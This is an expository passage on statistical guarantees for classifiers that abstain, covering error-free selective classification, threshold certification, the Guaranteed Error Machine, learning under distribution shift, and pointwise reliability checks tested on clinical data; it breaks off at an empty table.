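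Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a number is red if it is at or above some unknown cutoff and blue otherwise. If the highest blue example is 0.4172 and the lowest red one is 0.4174, the cutoff lies between them. The learner answers blue up to 0.4172 and red from 0.4174, and it abstains in the gap. With 10,000 examples, the gap contains about 0.02% of inputs on average, and at most 0.05% with 95% confidence, however the inputs are distributed.

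The 95% applies only to the acceptance rate. Every answer the learner gives is certain to be correct, which no distribution-free method could guarantee. The answers also stay correct if the input distribution changes. If every new input fell in the gap, the learner would abstain on all of them and make no errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) that no other error-free strategy can answer more often. If a strategy answers at a point where two consistent rules disagree, one of those rules contradicts the answer. The training data would be the same if that rule were the true one, so the strategy is not guaranteed to be error-free.

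When a rule is complicated, the list of candidates can be too long to store. Rivest and Sloan therefore rely on a teacher who breaks the rule into simple steps and teaches them one at a time. Their example is the US tax definition of a dependent. The learner first learns pieces such as "under 19 or in college", each with few enough candidates to list, and then combines them. It may still abstain on a very rare case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter with no surviving relatives in between.

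### How the acceptance rate can collapse

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with m examples and confidence 1 − δ, the learner abstains on at most a share

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

of inputs, where |H| is the number of rules. The standard bound on average error contains ln|H| instead of |H|, so certainty is far more expensive. With 10,000 examples, this limit on abstention is 0.7% for 100 rules and 7% for 1,000. Above about 14,400 rules it exceeds 100%, although any rule from such a class that fits all the examples has an average error of at most 0.13%.

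El-Yaniv and Wiener also show that some classes need this many examples, using rules that each colour one input red and all others blue. With 20,000 equally likely inputs and 10,000 examples, the red input is missing from the sample with probability 61%. The learner must then abstain on every unseen input, about 61% of the total, because any of them could be the red one. A classifier that always answered "blue" would be wrong on one input in 20,000.

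Infinite classes can be worse, because they can force the learner to abstain on every new input. In the running example, suppose the true rule colours the inside of an upright rectangle red, but the rectangle covers only a millionth of the square. All 10,000 examples will probably be blue. A tiny red rectangle around any untested point would also fit them, so the learner can't rule out either colour there. This is the two-worlds argument again, and it applies even though the class of upright rectangles has a VC dimension of only 4.

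El-Yaniv and Wiener prove the same for straight lines when the inputs lie on two arcs, one red and one blue, that bulge towards each other. For any untested point on the red arc, some line labels every example correctly but puts a sliver of the arc containing that point on the blue side. The acceptance rate is therefore zero at every sample size. Yet any line that fits 10,000 examples has an average error of at most about 1%, at 95% confidence.

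If the inputs instead come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions, the guaranteed acceptance rate for linear rules approaches 100% as the number of examples, m, grows. But the bound contains log m raised to a power that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, so it is informative only when there are few dimensions. The learner can apply the strategy without listing infinitely many lines. It adds the new point to the training set, once as red and once as blue, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the colours. If only one colour works, the learner answers with that colour.

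This guarantee depends on correct training labels and a class that contains the true rule. If someone recorded the blue example at 0.4172 as red, the learner would give wrong answers instead of abstaining between 0.4172 and the true cutoff. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, shows that when no rule in the class is perfect, a learner that abstains can, under a technical condition, give the same answers as the best rule in the class. Those answers are computationally hard to find, and they can still be wrong wherever the best rule is wrong.

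### Setting a confidence threshold with held-out data

Most developers cannot name a class that contains the true rule, but they can still make a trained classifier abstain whenever its confidence score, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen label, is below a threshold. If the tester fixes the threshold before the test, the accepted held-out points are independent draws from the distribution of accepted inputs, so the exact binomial limit applies. Suppose the classifier accepts 6,000 of 10,000 held-out points and gets 12 of those wrong. At 95% confidence, its average error on accepted inputs is at most 0.32%.

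A developer usually wants the classifier to answer as many inputs as possible within a target error rate, which means trying several thresholds. If she lists ten in advance and divides the 5% chance of failure among them, the limit for the same 12 errors rises to 0.40%. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied this approach to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a target error rate, and the procedure chooses a threshold that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, the paper reported a guaranteed error of 2% at 99.9% confidence with almost 60% of test images accepted, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

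Later methods avoid dividing the 5%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al., 2021) describes a procedure that can start with a strict threshold and lower it step by step until one fails the test. It can accept a threshold whose true error is above the target only if the first such threshold it tests passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. With a target of 0.35%, the threshold with 12 errors would pass if the stricter ones before it had passed, but it would fail if the 5% were divided by ten.

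Very strict thresholds are hard to certify because they leave few test points. If a threshold accepts only 500 of the 10,000, the limit is 0.6% even with no errors. Sometimes no threshold passes, so the classifier has to abstain on everything.

The guarantee limits only the average error rate over accepted inputs. With 60% of inputs accepted and a limit of 0.32%, the classifier could be wrong throughout a region holding 0.19% of all inputs, as long as it was confident there. The test does not ensure that confidence is low where the errors are.

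### The Guaranteed Error Machine

Campi's *Classification with Guaranteed Probability of Error* describes the Guaranteed Error Machine (GEM), an algorithm that returns 0, 1 or "unknown" and needs no held-out data. The user chooses a whole number k that controls how often it returns "unknown".

1. Start from one labelled example and grow a region around it until examples with the other label stop the growth.
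2. Give the whole region the starting example's label, and set aside the examples inside it.
3. Start again from the farthest example that stopped the growth.
4. Finish when k examples in total have stopped a region, or when no examples are left. Answer "unknown" outside all the regions.

Campi proves that with N examples, the probability of giving a wrong answer to a new input averages at most k/N, for any data distribution in which the inputs have a density. The argument resembles the one for conformal prediction. In a slightly idealised version of the algorithm, a new input gets a wrong answer exactly when it would have stopped a region if it had been one of the examples. The new input and the N − 1 examples other than the starting one are interchangeable, and k of these N points stop a region, so the probability is k/N. The practical algorithm is wrong no more often.

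The full distribution of the error is also known. With 1,000 examples and k = 25, the chance that training produces a classifier whose probability of a wrong answer exceeds 5% is about one in 40,000.

A developer can state this guarantee before collecting any data, but the no-free-lunch theorem rules out such a guarantee for a classifier that must always answer. On a difficult distribution, GEM still meets the guarantee by answering "unknown" more often.

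But the promise concerns the probability that the machine answers and is wrong, not the error rate among its answers. Campi's experiments on medical data show how different these can be:

| Data and setting | Inputs answered | Wrong answers among all inputs | Theoretical average | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, k = 10 | 49% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Breast tumours, k = 35 | 100% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
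| Diabetes, k = 10 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 25% |
| Diabetes, k = 250 | 100% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 31.7% |

On the diabetes data with k = 10, the machine answered only 36 of 760 test cases and got 9 of those answers wrong. It met its target mainly by abstaining, and a patient who received an answer would have had little reason to trust it. Conformal prediction has the same weakness if a classifier answers only when its prediction set contains a single label.

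### When the inputs change

In domain adaptation, a developer has labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled inputs from a new one, and wants a classifier that works on the new inputs.

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions that might make domain adaptation solvable: each input has the same label probabilities under both distributions (covariate shift); the two input distributions are close, as measured by the regions that the class can pick out; and some rule in the class has a low error on both distributions. They prove that if either closeness or the shared low-error rule is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the other two assumptions.

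A very fine chequerboard over the square shows how this can happen. Training inputs fall only on the black cells and are all red. New inputs fall only on the white cells. Every sizeable rectangle has about the same mass under both distributions, so a learner that uses rectangles cannot distinguish them. The inputs on the white cells could be all red or all blue. Colour depends only on position in both cases, so covariate shift holds. The available data are also the same in both cases, so any classifier the learner returns has an error of at least 50% in one of them.

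A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable data, reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Stronger assumptions help only to a degree. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* assumes that the distributions are very closely related and that a small class contains a perfect rule for the new task. The number of examples required still grows without limit as the input space gets larger, but most of them can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect.

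### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed letting the classifier abstain on individual new inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the definition, which they call PQ learning. One unknown rule from a known class labels both the training inputs and the new ones. With high probability, the algorithm must satisfy two conditions:

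- It abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution.
- At most a share ε of the new inputs get a wrong answer.

The new distribution can be anything. If it is entirely unfamiliar, the classifier may abstain on every input. If 90% of new inputs come from the training distribution and 10% from elsewhere, then with ε = 1% it abstains on at most about 11%. As with GEM, the error condition limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so at the same ε a classifier that answers only 2% of inputs could be wrong on half of those.

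Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm relaxes the requirement to answer only where consistent rules agree. It trains a classifier, then searches for another rule in the class that gives nearly the same labels on the training inputs but different ones on many of the new inputs. It abstains where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such rule remains. Because it allows a few errors, it doesn't have to abstain everywhere on the two arcs, as a learner that tolerated none did. Each search requires finding the rule with the fewest errors on a labelled set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

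### Certifying the new inputs as a whole, or declining

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), an algorithm examines labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, then either returns a classifier or declines the new distribution as a whole. Any classifier it returns must, with high probability, have an average error of at most ε on the new inputs. The algorithm must not decline when the training and new distributions are identical, because otherwise it could satisfy the definition by always declining.

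The definition allows an algorithm to decline after a harmless change. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes a similar fragility in the original form of testable learning, where an algorithm checks whether its data match an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and may decline even when they deviate only slightly. Researchers have since developed more tolerant versions.

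Deciding about a whole distribution seems much cruder than deciding about each input, but Klivans and colleagues prove that an efficient TDS algorithm for any class can be converted into an efficient PQ algorithm, provided it works for every training distribution. When the TDS algorithm declines, it has detected a difference between two samples. By replacing the examples in one sample with those from the other, one at a time, a developer can find a test that tells single inputs apart slightly better than chance. Combining many such tests divides the input space into regions. With ε = 1%, the final classifier treats them as follows:

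- Where the TDS algorithm accepts, it uses the classifier that the algorithm returns there.
- Where a region's training mass is at most 1% of its mass under the new distribution, it abstains. These regions contain at most 1% of training inputs in total.
- Where a region's new mass is at most 1% of its training mass, it gives an arbitrary answer, since at most 1% of new inputs fall in such regions.

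The classifier then answers at most about 2% of new inputs wrongly. Researchers already knew how to convert in the other direction, so the two problems are equally hard.

### What such certificates cost

PQ learning of linear rules is at least as hard as a problem about logical formulas that has been open for decades. The equivalence means that TDS learning of linear rules is too, even if a margin separates the two labels. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner, before it sees the new inputs, request labels for inputs of its choice. An efficient algorithm can then learn linear rules with no assumptions about either input distribution.

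Certificates also require enough unlabelled data to detect a harmful shift. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) note in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that no finite sample can establish that an arbitrary distribution on a continuous space is close to a given one in every respect. Even for 100 yes-or-no features, checking that inputs are uniform takes on the order of 2^50 examples, or about a million billion. Checking only the regions in some limited family is much easier. If the family has VC dimension d, about d/ε² examples are enough to detect any region whose mass is off by more than ε. For upright rectangles and ε = 1%, this takes on the order of 40,000 examples.

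*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example where learning is easy but certifying the result is not. There are n possible inputs, and every rule in the class gives all but at most √n of them the same label. If the inputs are uniform, a learner can predict the label of a single example everywhere, with an expected error on the order of 1/√n. For a million inputs, that is on the order of 0.1%. But if the inputs were concentrated on the 1,000 exceptions, the same prediction could be wrong nearly every time. Ruling this out takes on the order of √n unlabelled inputs, or 1,000 here, and that number grows without limit as n increases.

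Computing time can be a greater obstacle than data. For linear rules, when the labels may be noisy and the training inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, known algorithms take time that grows roughly as d^(1/ε²). In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) proves that, for a stronger form of the guarantee in this setting, a broad family of methods that includes gradient descent needs time that grows at least as fast as d^(c/ε) for some constant c, so halving ε squares this lower bound.

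The stronger form corrects a weakness in the usual guarantee for noisy labels. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 10% of inputs, the usual guarantee allows a certified classifier to be wrong on 30%, even when the distribution has not changed. Under the stronger form, an algorithm that handles shift can also be used to learn a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best rule's when there is no shift.

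Both forms still depend on unseen labels through the joint error, which is the lowest sum of training-distribution error and new-distribution error that any single rule in the class achieves. On the chequerboard, the joint error is zero if the white cells are red but about 100% if they are blue, in which case the certificate guarantees nothing. Stavropoulos notes that testers generally cannot estimate the joint error without labels from the new distribution. A tester who can obtain those labels can instead run a held-out test on the new inputs, which requires no assumption about the class.

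## What can data density and observed error patterns support?

Data density and observed errors can support an error bound for any group of inputs that a tester defines before seeing the test results. For a single input, they support only an estimate that assumes smoothness, or a score that ranks the input against others.

Developers often make a classifier abstain when its confidence is low. Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, argue that this confidence may be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, especially when the inputs have changed. They instead look for evidence in the data, using two principles that Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy set out in a 2019 tutorial. Under the density principle, a prediction is more trustworthy when the input resembles the training data. Under the local fit principle, it is more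 trustworthy when the classifier was right on similar known cases.

### How the two checks work

Nicora and colleagues apply the density principle one feature at a time. For each feature, such as age or heart rate, their algorithm records the borders of each class in the training data, which are the class's most extreme values and the values where it meets the other class. A new input scores 1 − j/m, where m is the number of features and j is the number on which the input falls outside these borders. An input that falls outside on 3 of 20 features scores 0.85, and it fails the check if the threshold is above 0.85. The researchers choose the threshold by trying several on validation data and keeping the one that best separates right predictions from wrong ones.

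This check requires only a few stored numbers per feature, but it ignores correlations between features, as Nicora and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose all the training points lay close to the square's diagonal from bottom left to top right. A new point near the top-left corner could have an ordinary value for each coordinate and still be far from every training point.

To apply the local fit principle, the algorithm finds the k known examples most similar to the new input and computes the classifier's accuracy on them. The prediction passes if this accuracy reaches a threshold. A prediction counts as reliable only if it passes both checks.

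The known examples can come from the training set or a separate validation set, but training examples can be misleading. The memorising predictor from the first section is right on every training point, so its local fit on training data is perfect everywhere, although it is wrong on half of all new inputs. Validation examples avoid this problem, but a small number of them gives only a weak bound. Five correct answers on random points from a fixed region would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate there is at most 45%.

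Nima Shahbazi and Abolfazl Asudeh use the data alone to estimate how likely an input is to be an outlier and how uncertain the labels around it are. They combine the two estimates into a strong distrust measure, which is high only when both are high, and a weak distrust measure, which is high when either is. Nicora and colleagues' rule resembles the weak measure because it rejects a prediction if even one check fails.

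### Intensive-care patients

Nicora and colleagues first tested their checks on simulated data with two overlapping classes of points in a plane. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on about 800 points, and added shifted points from one class to the test data. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The AUC was 86% for predictions that passed both checks and 64% for the rest. When they instead split predictions by the forest's own uncertainty, the AUCs were 75% and 72%.

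They then used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict which patients would die in hospital. They trained the forest only on men to simulate a group missing from the training data. About 72% of the 3,166 test patients were women. The forest classified about 85% of the test patients correctly, mainly because most patients survived, but it missed 447 of the 478 deaths.

| Method | Group | Patients | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
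|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and local fit | Reliable | 1,424 | 0 | 0% |
| Density and local fit | Unreliable | 1,732 | 467 | 27% |
| Forest's own uncertainty | Reliable | 2,139 | 129 | 6% |
| Forest's own uncertainty | Unreliable | 1,027 | 348 | 34% |

If the researchers fixed every threshold without looking at the test results, the 1,424 patients are a held-out sample of all the patients who pass both checks. The exact binomial upper limit on the error rate for such patients is then 0.21% at 95% confidence. However, the published counts do not add up. The full test set includes 447 missed deaths, but the reliable group has none and the unreliable group has 437. If the other ten deaths belong in the reliable group, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

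Only 8 patients in the reliable group died, so predicting survival for the whole group would have been wrong 0.6% of the time. Nearly all the patients who died were in the unreliable group, where the forest identified 23 deaths and missed 437. A doctor who used these checks would get dependable predictions mostly for patients who were likely to survive anyway.

The comparison is also harder because the density and local fit checks flagged 55% of patients, while the forest's uncertainty flagged 32%. A reviewer who added 705 random patients to the shorter list would find a total of about 390 errors, compared with 467 on the longer list. The two checks still seem better here, but a fair test would rank patients by each method and review the same number from each list.

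The checks barely detected that women were missing from the training data. They passed 44% of predictions for women and 47% for men. The forest's uncertainty passed 66% and 70%, respectively.

### Checking reliability without the training data

A hospital that uses another hospital's classifier may not be allowed to see the patient records used to train it. *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024) describes RelAI, a software tool that performs both checks without those records.

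To apply the density principle, RelAI uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. A developer trains the autoencoder on the classifier's training data, so it should reconstruct similar inputs well and dissimilar ones badly. An input fails the check if its reconstruction error is above a threshold.

For local fit, the developer adds random noise to the training examples to create artificial points. She labels each artificial point "reliable" if the classifier is accurate enough on the nearest real examples, and "unreliable" otherwise. She then trains a second classifier to predict these labels and gives the user that classifier instead of the records.

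In a simulation much like the 2022 one, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 shifted points. The points it missed lay in an area that also contained training points. Peracchio and colleagues compared three methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

| Method | Reliable group | Unreliable group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelAI | 85.6% | 68.2% | 17.4 points |
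| Forest's own uncertainty | 76.9% | 71.0% | 5.9 points |
| Feature borders and local fit, from 2022 | 78.2% | 73.0% | 5.2 points |

RelAI separated the groups best, but the 2022 method no longer had a clear advantage over the forest's uncertainty. The 2022 method's earlier success may have depended on details of the first simulation.

The researchers set the autoencoder's threshold at the 98th percentile of the validation errors, so it flags about 2% of familiar inputs, whatever their distribution. This follows from the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. The share of unfamiliar inputs it will flag depends on what those inputs are, so that share can't be derived the same way.

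They also tried RelAI on patients with multiple sclerosis, using only the density principle. A forest predicted whether the disease would get worse. They trained it on 193 patients diagnosed within 500 days of their first symptoms. Of the 202 test patients, 37 were diagnosed within the same period and 165 later. The autoencoder didn't receive the delay before diagnosis, so it had to detect the difference from the other features.

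The autoencoder classed 62 test patients as reliable, with a median delay of about 870 days, and 140 as unreliable, with a median delay of about 1,476 days. The difference was statistically significant, but the check did not separate familiar from unfamiliar patients well. Three-quarters of the patients classed as reliable had delays of at least about 563 days, so at least 46 of the 165 unfamiliar patients passed and at least 21 of the 37 familiar ones failed. The false alarms may have occurred because the researchers set the threshold at the largest reconstruction error on the training patients, whose data the autoencoder had already learned to reconstruct.

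The forest did noticeably better on the 62 patients who passed. A later article, *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), also reports higher accuracy for reliable predictions. But 62 patients is a small sample. Even if the forest had classified all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would have been 4.7% at 95% confidence.

The checks can also pass some groups of people more often than others. People from towns made up 81% of the patients who passed and 41% of those who failed, and all five non-Caucasian patients failed. Peracchio and colleagues suggest using such differences to detect unfairness. A low density score may mean only that the training data included few people from a group, and the forest may still classify them correctly.

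### A benchmark in which some methods failed

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different data sets and classifiers. *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) compares several under the same conditions, using 4,412 records from a private hospital in Indonesia. A simple classifier used blood tests, age and sex to predict whether a patient needed inpatient or outpatient care. It was right only 73% of the time, which suited the comparison because a nearly perfect classifier would have made few errors for the methods to detect.

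In *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context*, Correia (2025) repeated the comparison over ten random splits of the data, each with about 440 test predictions. He sorted predictions into ten intervals by reliability score and checked whether errors became rarer as the scores rose. The table gives averages.

| Method | Score of 0.1 or less | Score above 0.9 | Did errors fall as scores rose? |
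|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 407 | 26 | No |
| DBSCAN clustering | 305 | 64 | No |
| Number of nearby examples with the predicted label | 87 | 134 | Only for predictions of inpatient care |
| Weighted neighbours for and against the prediction | 267 | 0 | Yes, but only about 2 predictions scored above 0.5 |
| Density and local fit combined | 105 | 26 | Yes |

The clustering methods group nearby training examples and give an input a high score if it falls within a large group. Most inputs fell outside every group, and those inside large groups were no more likely to get a correct prediction. Subtractive clustering had the same problem in a second study of heart patients, where it gave 116 of 137 predictions the lowest scores.

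The best method scores each prediction by multiplying three numbers: a measure of how many training examples lie near the input, the share of those neighbours whose true label matches the prediction, and the share to which the classifier gives that same label. For predictions of outpatient care, the error rate fell from about 39% in the lowest score interval to 7% in the highest.

Correia defines reliability as the probability that a prediction is correct, but predictions of outpatient care with reliability scores of 0.1 or less were right about 61% of the time. The scores rank predictions, but a developer would have to calibrate them on fresh data before a user could read them as probabilities.

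The small groups also make the results uncertain. The highest interval held about 25 predictions of outpatient care per split. Two errors in 25 would give an upper limit of 23% on the error rate at 95% confidence. The ten splits reuse the same records and train ten different classifiers, so an analyst cannot pool their results as one larger test. For inpatient care, the highest interval had no errors, but it held only about one prediction per split.

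### From an error pattern to a bound

A tester can validly bound the error rate in part of the input space by counting errors in groups she fixed in advance. Suppose she divides the unit square into 100 cells with sides of 0.1 before seeing the test data. She then draws 100 held-out points independently from the inputs that occur in each cell, for a total of 10,000.

If she names one cell before the test and finds no errors in it, the binomial upper limit on its error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. To make a claim about all 100 cells together, she can divide the 5% chance of a wrong limit equally among them. Each cell's limit must then hold with 99.95% confidence, which raises the limit for a cell with no errors to about 7.3%.

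| Errors among 100 points in a cell | Limit if she named this cell in advance | Limit if all 100 limits must hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 27.7% | 36% |

If there are no observed errors anywhere, the limit for the whole square is still 0.03%. This is much lower than the 7.3% limit from counting cell by cell, because errors in one cell add little to the overall rate. By the argument about average error in small regions, the 0.03% limit also implies that every cell holding 1% of inputs has an error rate of at most 3%. This limit covers all the cells at once, so in this case counting cell by cell gives a weaker result.

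Separate counts are useful when the classifier makes errors. Suppose it makes 20, all in one cell. The limit for the whole square rises to 0.29%, which implies a limit of 29% for each cell, even the 99 without errors. With separate counts, the tester can report 7.3% for each error-free cell and 36% for the other. She must choose between the two methods before the test or divide the 5% between them. If she divides it equally, the limit is 3.7% per cell when there are no errors at all. Otherwise, it is 8.0% for each error-free cell.

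Counting errors separately in each cell also helps with rare inputs. If a cell holds only 0.1% of inputs, its error rate could be as high as 30% even when the average error is within the 0.03% limit. If the tester can collect 100 points from that cell and all are classified correctly, she can report an upper limit of 7.3% on its error rate, alongside the limits for the other cells.

To lower the joint limit to 1%, she would need 757 correct answers in each cell, or 75,700 in total. Adding features quickly makes this impractical. If she splits the range of each of ten features in half, she gets 1,024 cells, and 10,000 test points provide only about ten per cell. Even if all ten in a cell are correct, the joint limit is about 63%.

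### Drawing the cells after seeing the errors

These bounds fail if the tester chooses the region because the classifier did well there. Suppose the classifier's true error rate is 1% everywhere in the square, with the errors scattered at random. A cell with 100 test points has a 37% chance of showing no errors, so about 37 of the 100 cells will show none. If she combines them into a "safe region", it will contain about 3,700 test points and no errors. The usual formula then gives an upper bound of 0.08% on the error rate there, but the true rate is still 1%.

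The formula assumes that the test results did not affect the choice of region. But she kept only the cells with no test errors, so the region was certain to have a perfect record.

The simplest fix is to test the region again with fresh data. If she draws 3,700 new points from the same 37 cells, she can expect about 37 errors, which would give an upper limit of about 1.3% on the region's error rate. She can also split her original data, using one half to find a promising region and the other half to test it.

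She could also correct the limit using only the original data, by accounting for all 2^100 regions she could have formed from the 100 cells. If she divides the 5% equally among them, the limit for 3,700 correct answers and no errors is about 1.9%. This limit is valid for the region she selected, but it is more than 20 times the 0.08% she first calculated.

This correction works only because she fixed the cells before the test. If she can draw any shape after seeing the results, she can cut a tiny hole around each observed error and call the rest of the square safe. Any classifier would have a perfect test record in a region drawn this way, so the record is no evidence about new inputs there.

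A density or local fit score can also define a region. If the tester fixes the threshold in advance, she can bound the error rate among inputs that pass it, just as she can for a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. The bound is valid even if the score predicts reliability poorly, though a better score will usually give a lower bound or let more inputs pass.

### Weighting cells by use

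Errors matter more in the parts of the input space that people use most. If a tester knows each cell's error rate and its share of use, the average error is

average error = sum over all cells of (share of use × error rate in the cell).

Suppose 99 cells have an error rate of 0.1% and one has 5%. If every cell receives the same share of inputs, the average error rate is about 0.15%. If the cell with the 5% rate receives 20% of inputs and the others share the rest, the average rises to 1.08%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

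Xingyu Zhao, Wei Huang and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks in 2021. They borrowed the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use, from software engineering. They make the cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should share one correct label. An engineer can then generate many inputs in a cell and count how often the classifier assigns a different label, without anyone having to label the generated inputs.

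The approach relies on the label separation discussed earlier. If the boundary between red and blue runs through a cell, she will count some correct answers as errors and some errors as correct. She also needs to know how inputs are distributed within each cell. Suppose a cell with sides of 0.1 contains a faulty patch with sides of 0.01. The error rate is 1% if inputs fall evenly over the cell, but 100% if they all fall in the patch. She also has to estimate each cell's share of use, and mistakes in those estimates affect the average.

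The tester with 100 held-out points per cell doesn't need the first assumption because she has correct labels for her points. If her joint limit is 7.3% in every cell, the average error is also at most 7.3%, however people divide their use among the cells. She can get a lower limit if she knows each cell's share of use before the test. If she then finds no errors in any cell, the worst case puts all the remaining possible error in the most-used cell, so the limit is about 3% times that cell's share. This is 0.03% if use is equal across cells and 1.5% if half of all inputs fall in one cell. These limits still require the inputs within each cell to follow the same distribution in use as in the test.

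### Local calibration

A classifier's probabilities can be right on average but wrong in every part of the input space. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident at every point of the square, but is right 90% of the time in the left half and 50% in the right half. It is calibrated overall because it is right 70% of the time. Its local calibration error, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy near a given input, is 20 percentage points almost everywhere.

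*Towards instance-wise calibration* (Dey, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in forecasts of numerical quantities, such as the distance to a galaxy. It points out that a model can pass the usual calibration test even if it ignores its input and gives every galaxy the same distribution of distances. For a correct forecast, the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The test checks for this pattern only over all galaxies together, so opposite errors can cancel out.

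Their method uses regression to estimate how that share varies with the input. It shows where forecasts tend to be too high, too low or too narrow, and then corrects them. In a benchmark of galaxy distances, the corrected forecasts were better calibrated at individual inputs than those from 11 other methods.

But estimates like these combine information from similar inputs, and the analyst has to decide what counts as similar. In the square, a window with sides of 0.1 contains about 100 of 10,000 random labels. If the classifier is right 70% of the time there, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A window with sides of 0.02 contains only about four labels, so the standard error rises to about 23 points. The larger window gives a steadier estimate, but it may hide differences in accuracy within the window.

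Prior information can stabilise estimates from small windows. *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) combines a direct estimate of local reliability with a Bayesian-smoothed one. For example, if a classifier was right on all three known cases near an input, the direct estimate of its accuracy there is 100%. Adding prior information with the weight of 20 cases at 90% accuracy lowers the estimate to (18 + 3)/23, or about 91%. When the two estimates differ a lot, the local evidence may be sparse or misleading. The smoothed estimate can still be wrong if the prior doesn't suit that part of the input space.

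### Where distance and density mislead

Both principles depend on a useful measure of similarity, which is easier to find for a few features than for many. With 10,000 random points in the square, the nearest point to a new input is typically about 0.005 away, and the average point is about 100 times farther. With 784 independent coordinates, the same number as the pixels in an MNIST image, the nearest of 10,000 random points is about 10.6 away and the average point is about 11.4 away, so the nearest example is hardly more similar to the new input than one chosen at random.

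Real images are less extreme because their pixels are strongly related. Engineers can also measure distances between the features a trained network extracts instead of between pixels. This often groups similar objects better, but an unusual input will look familiar if the network ignores the feature that makes it unusual.

In high dimensions, density models can also give high densities to inputs unlike their training data. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The models gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A user who trusted every high-density input would therefore have accepted the SVHN images.

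A simple model shows how this can happen. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number were drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density would be highest at the all-zero image, about 10^667 times higher than at a typical image. But practically no images would be close to the all-zero image, because their distance from it would nearly always be within a few units of 55. Few inputs may fall near a point of high density, because the region around it can have very little volume.

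Density also depends on how a developer records the data. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. If the developer records x² instead, the density of x² is 100 times higher at 0.0001 than at 1. The inputs haven't changed, but a density threshold could now accept some and reject others.

There are limits to what a detector for unfamiliar inputs can learn from familiar examples alone. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no algorithm can learn this task in several natural settings, including when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. If green points begin to appear in the square at the same positions as red and blue ones, a detector that receives only the position cannot recognise them. Even if unfamiliar inputs appear only in part of the square, the best place to flag depends on where they fall and how common they are, and the training data contain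 no information about either. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, including some cases where only finitely many familiar distributions can occur.

A detector trained only on familiar inputs can have a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its detection rate depends on assumptions about the unfamiliar ones. In the PQ learning discussed earlier, by contrast, the algorithm has a sample of the new inputs before deciding when to abstain.

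Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. In the running example, the faulty patch of mass 0.0001 has as many inputs per unit of area as the rest of the square, so the density check gives no warning. If all 10,000 test points miss the patch, which happens 37% of the time, the classifier labels every nearby test point correctly. An input in the patch then gets perfect scores on both checks even though the classifier mislabels it.

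The density check can also reject correct answers. In the first simulation by Nicora and colleagues, the classifier got only some of the shifted points wrong. Someone who knows the correct rule can apply it far from any example, as a mathematician can add two numbers she has never seen together.

### What a tester can report about one input

Suppose a user submits an input with a high density score from one of the 100 cells. The classifier correctly classified all 100 test points in that cell and the five validation examples nearest the input. If the tester named that cell in advance, she can report with 95% confidence that the classifier gets at most 3% of inputs from it wrong. This measured bound describes the cell as a whole, not the user's particular input.

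To turn it into a bound for that input, she needs to assume that the error varies smoothly. Suppose the pointwise error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. It can then vary by at most 0.05 within a cell with sides of 0.1, so the error at any input there is at most 3% + 5% = 8%. This assumption is false for a classifier with a small faulty patch, because its pointwise error jumps from 0 to 1 at the patch's edge.

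| Statement | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
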